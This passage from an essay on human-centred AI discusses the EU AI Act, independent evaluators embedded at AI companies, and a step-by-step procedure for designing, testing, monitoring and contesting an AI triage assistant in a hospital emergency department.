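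The Act focuses on rights, much like the papers that Sigfrids and colleagues criticised. It sets minimum protections and bans some practices, but it doesn't require permitted systems to make life better. That may be as much as a product law can do. People disagree about what a good life involves, and a regulator who could forbid software for failing to promote flourishing would have enormous discretion. The stronger form of the criticism is that governments might do nothing beyond the Act and treat a lawful system as a desirable one. A hospital could meet every duty in the Act with a system that both its patients and its nurses dislike.

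The Act goes furthest in answering the charge of vagueness. It doesn't define "human-centric" among the dozens of terms in Article 3, but it imposes specific duties, such as appointing a competent overseer and keeping logs. An inspector can check these duties, and an organisation that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Sigfrids and colleagues worried about "ethics washing", in which an organisation cites ethical guidelines and changes nothing. A company can't satisfy Article 26 that way, but until standards or courts settle what effective oversight means, it could still appoint a well-trained reviewer, give her two minutes per case and claim to have complied.

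### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the most consequential decisions are made before a system reaches any deployer. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Outsiders have therefore depended heavily on laboratories' own accounts of what their unreleased models can do.

In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research,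 Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

These evaluators know the technology, can see more than any customer, and don't have to clear hundreds of cases a day, all advantages that human overseers often lack. Shneiderman treats independent oversight as the basis for trusting a system, and lists accounting firms, insurers, government agencies and professional bodies among those who could provide it. An outsider's report is worth more than a company's own assurance, even if a few passages are missing.

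The limits on publication matter most when the findings are bad. A company has legitimate reasons to remove trade secrets or details that would help someone attack its systems, but the passage that explains how a safeguard failed may contain those details. Readers could judge a redacted report better if the evaluators were free to state where the company had removed text and whether this changed their conclusions. A warning also has to appear before a model's release to influence the decision to release it.

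Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. A bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the arrangement. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release. The AI Office has powers closer to an examiner's, but they apply to systems on the market.

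Evaluators also need continued access to do their work, which could make them cautious about findings that would embarrass the host company. METR is the only organisation with a place in both companies. It can therefore compare them, but its blind spots, or its wish to be invited back, could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

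## How would one design for the whole human-AI system?

Evaluators in a laboratory can report what a model can do, but not whether it will suit the people in a particular hospital or workplace. The organisation that wants to use the AI system has to find that out, preferably before it signs a contract.

Suppose a hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day is considering an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Triage nurses have three to five minutes for each patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The assistant resembles one that nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes how that system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's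 complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency. In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse then makes the decision.

The nurses and doctors are the users, and the patients are affected persons. Because the patients share a queue, moving one forward moves others back.

The table sets out a procedure for the hospital that combines parts of several frameworks, because none of those discussed below covers every step. The stopping conditions are examples. The hospital should agree on its own conditions before it has any results, while nobody has a reason to loosen them.

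| Step | Method | Who takes part | What would stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the system's boundary | Interviews; observation of several shifts | Nurses, doctors, receptionists, ambulance crews, bed managers | Patients wait mainly for reasons that triage can't affect |
| 2. List users and affected persons | Interviews; study of past records | Patients, carers, interpreters, disability groups | The hospital can't reach a group that the tool is likely to harm |
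| 3. Decide whether to use AI | Participatory workshops; impact assessment | Staff, patients and managers, without the vendor | A simpler remedy would work as well |
| 4. Divide tasks and authority | Rehearsals with past cases; simulation of the queue | Nurses, doctors, technicians, lawyers | No nurse would have the time or authority to overrule the tool |
| 5. Set measures | Workshops; measurements before launch | The same people and a statistician | Nobody can measure harm to patients |
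| 6. Test before release | Silent running; simulated shifts; randomised trial | Nurses, patients, an independent safety committee | Nurses miss more emergencies, overall or in any group |
| 7. Monitor | Audits; repeated skill tests and surveys | Nurses, analysts, a patients' panel | Results cross an agreed limit |
| 8. Let people contest and change the system | Reassessment on request; regular reviews | Any patient or member of staff | The vendor withholds records or refuses necessary changes |

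### Where the system ends

Wei Xu's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* describes four "design paradigms" that can help set the system's boundary. In the hospital, the first, human-in/on-the-loop, covers the nurse and the screen. Organisation-in-the-loop adds rotas, workflows and lines of responsibility. Ecosystem-in-the-loop adds other organisations and their AI, such as software the ambulance service uses to choose a hospital. Society-in-the-loop adds the law, public trust, education and the economy, and treats society as "an active participant" in shaping AI.

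*Enabling Human-Centered AI* (Xu and Gao, 2023) proposed only three layers: project teams, organisations and society. The ecosystem matters here because the ambulance software and the triage assistant could each work well but together send too many patients to the same department.

The paradigms make a good checklist. A team that studied only the nurse and the screen might never learn that patients wait because the wards upstairs are full. But the checklist doesn't show how much weight to give each level, and Xu acknowledges that researchers still have to develop methods for building society's views into AI. For this hospital, society-in-the-loop could mean asking local people whether software should help rank patients at all, and publishing the results if it does.

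The list also needs to include people who are not in the waiting room. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) highlights less obvious participants, including activists, practitioners and people who contribute data. Here, they include former patients whose records helped train the assistant. Interpreters belong on the list too. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research from Lebanon in which triage AI needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness before it was accurate enough.

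### Does the hospital need AI?

Gasson's dual-cycle model puts this question before any design work, but many project teams ask it too late. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research that found most participation happens after developers have made the core decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in AI for public space should begin when a city commissions and buys a system. The same applies to hospitals. Patients can influence which system a hospital buys before it signs the contract, but afterwards they may be able to influence only the settings.

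It would help the workshop to estimate how much time the assistant could save. According to the review of emergency nursing, AI cut triage time by 23% in one Chinese department. If triage takes four minutes, that saves 55 seconds per patient, or about three hours of nursing time a day. That is useful, but a patient who waits three hours for a doctor would hardly notice. The case for the assistant therefore rests mostly on whether it identifies urgent patients whom nurses miss. If the main problem is a shortage of doctors in the evening, another doctor might do more good.

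The organisers have to offer such alternatives and accept "no" as an answer. Otherwise they risk "participation washing", which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes as participation that benefits the designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for undemocratic decisions.

### Dividing tasks and authority

The hospital has to simulate the whole queue before it chooses a rule for combining the nurses' judgements with the assistant's. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily patients are urgent. The nurses recognise 17 of them and wrongly mark 18 of the other 180 as urgent. The assistant is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. If the department treated a patient as urgent whenever either the nurse or the assistant marked them so, it would miss an urgent patient only about once every two days, compared with three a day now. But the number of patients marked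 urgent would rise from 35 to about 54, so with the same number of doctors, urgent patients could wait longer.

Nurses also need to be able to disagree with the assistant. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann argues that managers should allow time for checking the AI's output and make clear that they appreciate staff who challenge it. Other people need to understand the nurses' decisions, so a doctor should be able to see that a nurse changed a rating and why. Herrmann also suggests that people form their own view before they see the AI's, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions.

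In the Shanghai departments, nurses' willingness to use the assistant was associated with psychological safety, roughly the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, and with how risky they thought the system was. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't establish which caused which.

### Measuring what people keep

Each measure should follow from a goal. Xu's "requirement hierarchy" starts with broad goals and works down through principles and guidelines to requirements that a team can test. "Keep nurses in control" might become "a nurse can change a rating within five seconds, and the change takes effect at once". This requirement is easy to test, but it doesn't cover whether the nurse will still know when a rating needs changing after two years of working with the assistant.

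*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations still focus on immediate joint performance, which can hide a loss of competence. Two other 2026 works propose more detailed measures.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to judge coding agents by four qualities as well as by whether they complete tasks. Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches the user's. Steerability is how closely its behaviour after the user intervenes matches what the user wanted. Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions. Verifiability is how well people can judge the agent's output:

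*V* = E[*A*(*s*, *y*\*)]

Here *s* is the user's judgement of an output, *y*\* is the correct judgement, *A* measures how well the two agree, and E is the average over many outputs.

A nurse who correctly judged 40 out of 50 recommendations would score 0.8. But if only two of the 50 were wrong, a nurse who approved them all without reading them would score 0.96, so the hospital should include plenty of bad recommendations. Verifiability is the closest of the four to human understanding. The other three describe how well the agent responds to people, not what people can do once the agent is gone.

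Ding and colleagues come closer to that. Their "combodied" agents (from "companion" and "body") would track and support a person's condition over time. They propose eight measures of whether such an agent preserves its user's agency: autonomy, the ability to contest and correct the agent, informed decisions, capability, overreliance, reversibility and accountability, respect for consent, and relationships with other people. They would compare people with and without the agent, and would report severe failures separately so that a good average could not offset, say, an irreversible action taken without consent.

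These eight measures have been proposed but not validated, and Ding and colleagues list health care among the areas that still lack a suitable benchmark. All eight focus on the user, so the hospital would have to adapt them for patients.

| What people should keep | How the hospital could measure it | Limits of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' understanding | Show them recommendations, half of them wrong, and count correct judgements | Easy to score, but every assistant makes different mistakes, so the hospital needs its own set of cases |
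| Nurses' competence | Have them triage past cases without the assistant before launch and every six months | Easy to score where the outcome is known, but written cases leave out how a patient looks and sounds |
| Nurses' agency | Count how often they overrule the assistant and what happens next; survey them repeatedly | No validated overall measure; few overrides could mean a good tool or timid nurses |
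| Patients' agency | Ask whether they know why they are waiting and how to get a reassessment; count how many requests succeed | No validated measure; the hospital would have to write and pilot its own questions |

The surveys matter because behaviour alone is ambiguous. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining data on what people do with repeated measures of how competent and autonomous they feel and how much they trust the system. If the assistant also began to interrupt nurses with unrequested warnings about people in the waiting room, the hospital would need to measure whether the interruptions were well timed. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) lists timing, contestability and long-term impact among the things existing evaluations of such agents don't cover well enough.

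A loss of competence may be hard to reverse. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, presents a mathematical model in which skill and reliance on a tool affect each other. In the model, once the tool's availability passes a critical point, users hand over the task completely and their skill collapses. Their skill recovers only when availability falls far below that point. If one nurse first builds up skill and another first builds up reliance, they could therefore end up in opposite, lasting states even with the same access to the assistant.

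Krakauer compared the model with data on map use, arithmetic and language models, but triage may be different. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no detectable loss of skill after they lost access to their AI. Still, the precautions are easy to take. New nurses could learn triage without the assistant, and the hospital could respond to the first small decline in test scores.

### Testing before release

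The hospital could first run the assistant silently, rating patients without showing anyone the ratings. This would show how accurate it is for local patients without affecting their care. Simulated shifts would then show how nurses respond to it. Finally, a trial could randomly assign shifts to use the assistant or not. Together with the silent ratings, the trial would show whether nurses and the assistant do better together than either does alone.

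*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports encouraging results for AI triage. The study randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. Complications occurred in 4.42% of patients with the AI system and 10.25% with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard methods. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI, and patients were more satisfied.

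These effects are remarkably large for a change in how a department sorts its patients. But they come from a single busy department, so a hospital with different patients and staff can't count on the same results. The wider evidence was thin until recently. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, found only eight studies from 2014 to 2024 that met their criteria.

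A trial can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of patients, or ten a day, speak little of the local language, and nurses dangerously underestimate the urgency of 1% of them. A trial would need about 2,300 of these patients with the assistant and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. This hospital would take about 15 months to see all 4,600. It could run the trial jointly with other hospitals, or count a more common warning sign, such as doctors later raising a patient's urgency rating.

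### When something new arrives

A trial tests the assistant only on the illnesses that occur during it. Suppose a new infection begins like flu, and the assistant keeps rating it as mild. A nurse who disagrees once may assume she is wrong. The staff may recognise the danger only when nurses, doctors and the laboratory compare what they have seen.

In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) argues that AI should support collective sense-making, in which people work out together what an ambiguous situation means. Of the 101 papers on human-centred AI that Comes reviewed, 66 dealt with AI supporting a single decision-maker and only 22 with AI that works with several people at once.

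One of the three changes Comes proposes is that automation should leave people room to reinterpret a situation. One way to do this is "graceful degradation", in which a system slows down, shows where its information came from, invites dissent and, if necessary, hands the decision back to people. The triage assistant could do this whenever nurses overrule it much more often than usual.

People also need control over networks of systems, since a network can cause harm even when each system in it works properly. Comes suggests "circuit breakers" to stop one automated decision from setting off others. If several hospitals used the same assistant, a regional team could compare the times staff overrode it and notice an outbreak that looked like a few odd cases at each hospital.

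The third change is to make the values in a system explicit and open to revision. People may also decide that AI should leave some questions alone.

Comes presents this as a research agenda and has not tested whether it makes anyone safer. Sense-making also takes time, which a triage nurse doesn't have, so most of it would have to happen away from the desk, perhaps in ten minutes at the change of shift.

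### Contesting and changing the system

A patient who thinks her rating is wrong should be able to have a nurse reassess her without the assistant. She needs this option while she is waiting, because a six-week complaints procedure would be too late to help if she is having a heart attack.

Staff also need a way to change the assistant, and Herrmann's two industrial cases show what disagreements this could cause. In one, at a German car manufacturer, software that predicted machine breakdowns produced many false alarms, and an operator had to inspect the machine each time. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the software, partly because they feared operators would change the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about individual machines.

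At a pump manufacturer, service technicians and data analysts investigated the AI's unusual findings together. When they understood a finding, they could add it as a rule to simpler software whose warnings were easier to explain.

The hospital could let any nurse propose a change to the assistant and test it on past cases. A group of nurses, doctors and analysts would then decide whether to adopt it. This would use the nurses' knowledge without letting one tired nurse make the assistant less cautious just to reduce her own workload.

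### Do these methods improve results?

Participation seems to uncover problems. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can improve a system's performance and reveal risks its developers can't see. *The urban right to AI* describes a project in which patients, clinicians and ethicists worked on medical AI. They identified risks of bias and improved accountability, although limited resources held them back.

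It is much less clear whether patients end up healthier. Herrmann's study of the car manufacturer relied on company documents and four interviews, and aimed to describe the options, not to compare their results. Boğa's trial tested a triage system, not the process used to design it. Better evidence would come from a trial of 20 hospitals that bought the same assistant, with ten chosen at random to follow the full procedure and the other ten using the vendor's normal installation. Researchers could then compare missed emergencies, waiting times and nurses' unaided skill.

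### Cost, delay and who turns up

The procedure takes a lot of time and money. Twelve people attending six three-hour workshops spend 216 hours, or about ten weeks of the nursing time that the assistant might save. *The urban right to AI* adds training, facilitation, translation and continuing pay for participants. Herrmann suggests that the organisational effort grows when the technology is imprecise, the problems are unusual and the work is collaborative, but presents this as a hypothesis without empirical support. All three conditions apply to triage. The time and expense seem reasonable for a system that would help to rank 73,000 patients a year, but not for one that reminds staff to submit their holiday dates.

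Delay is a more serious objection, because it can hurt patients too. If the hospital could match the fall in complications in Boğa's trial, waiting six months would mean about 2,100 extra complications. The hospital can shorten the wait by holding workshops while the assistant runs silently. It should not skip the trial, since it doesn't yet know whether the benefit is real. During a crisis, it could suspend or restrict the assistant immediately and consult people afterwards.

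People who come to workshops may also have more free time and confidence than most. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes a workshop series that recruited new people each time. This brought in more perspectives, but participants did not see how their work developed. The hospital could pay a small permanent panel, invite newcomers at each stage, and check the panel's views against a survey of randomly chosen patients.

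Even a representative panel may have little influence. *ONION* (2025) discusses a "participatory ceiling", a limit on involvement that results from unequal power. The hospital could raise that ceiling by letting the panel suspend the assistant for two weeks and requiring the hospital's board to respond publicly within that time.

Companies have their own reasons to resist. A vendor may present a high acceptance rate as proof of quality, and Ding and colleagues warn that commercial incentives can encourage dependence. The hospital has most leverage before it signs a contract. It could insist on access to records, results for each group of patients, notice of updates and the right to suspend the assistant without penalty. It should also refuse any contract that pays the vendor for each recommendation a nurse accepts. If a vendor rejects these terms, the hospital might still get them by buying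 jointly with other hospitals.

### Settling a conflict openly

People would disagree about the rule that either the nurse or the assistant can mark a patient as urgent. In the example, it catches two or three more emergencies a day but adds about 16 patients who don't need to be in the urgent queue. Relatives of someone who died in the waiting room might support it. Nurses might expect the queue to become unmanageable, and a patient with a painful broken wrist would wait longer.

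Xu recommends ethical review boards for such conflicts, but a board still needs a procedure. Comes takes three questions from work on social choice: who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. The hospital could answer them in that order, starting by naming the groups with a say, including representatives for small children and others who can't speak for themselves.

It would then give everyone the same forecasts of missed emergencies, waiting times and staff workload for each option. These may help them find a compromise, such as having a second nurse check each patient whom the assistant marks as urgent but the first nurse does not. There would be about 19 such patients a day, and at four minutes each, the checks would use about 75 minutes of the three hours saved. The department could then catch most of the additional emergencies without adding all the false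 alarms to the urgent queue.

The groups should agree on how to decide before they see the forecasts. They might first exclude anything they consider unacceptable whatever the benefits, such as ranking patients by their ability to pay. Comes points out that people often refuse to trade such values against others, but that a formula would treat them as exchangeable. If the groups still disagreed about the remaining options, the clinical director would choose one and publish her reasons and the objections she had rejected. After three months, the hospital would publish the actual waiting times and missed emergencies beside the forecasts, and any group could use the comparison to reopen the decision.
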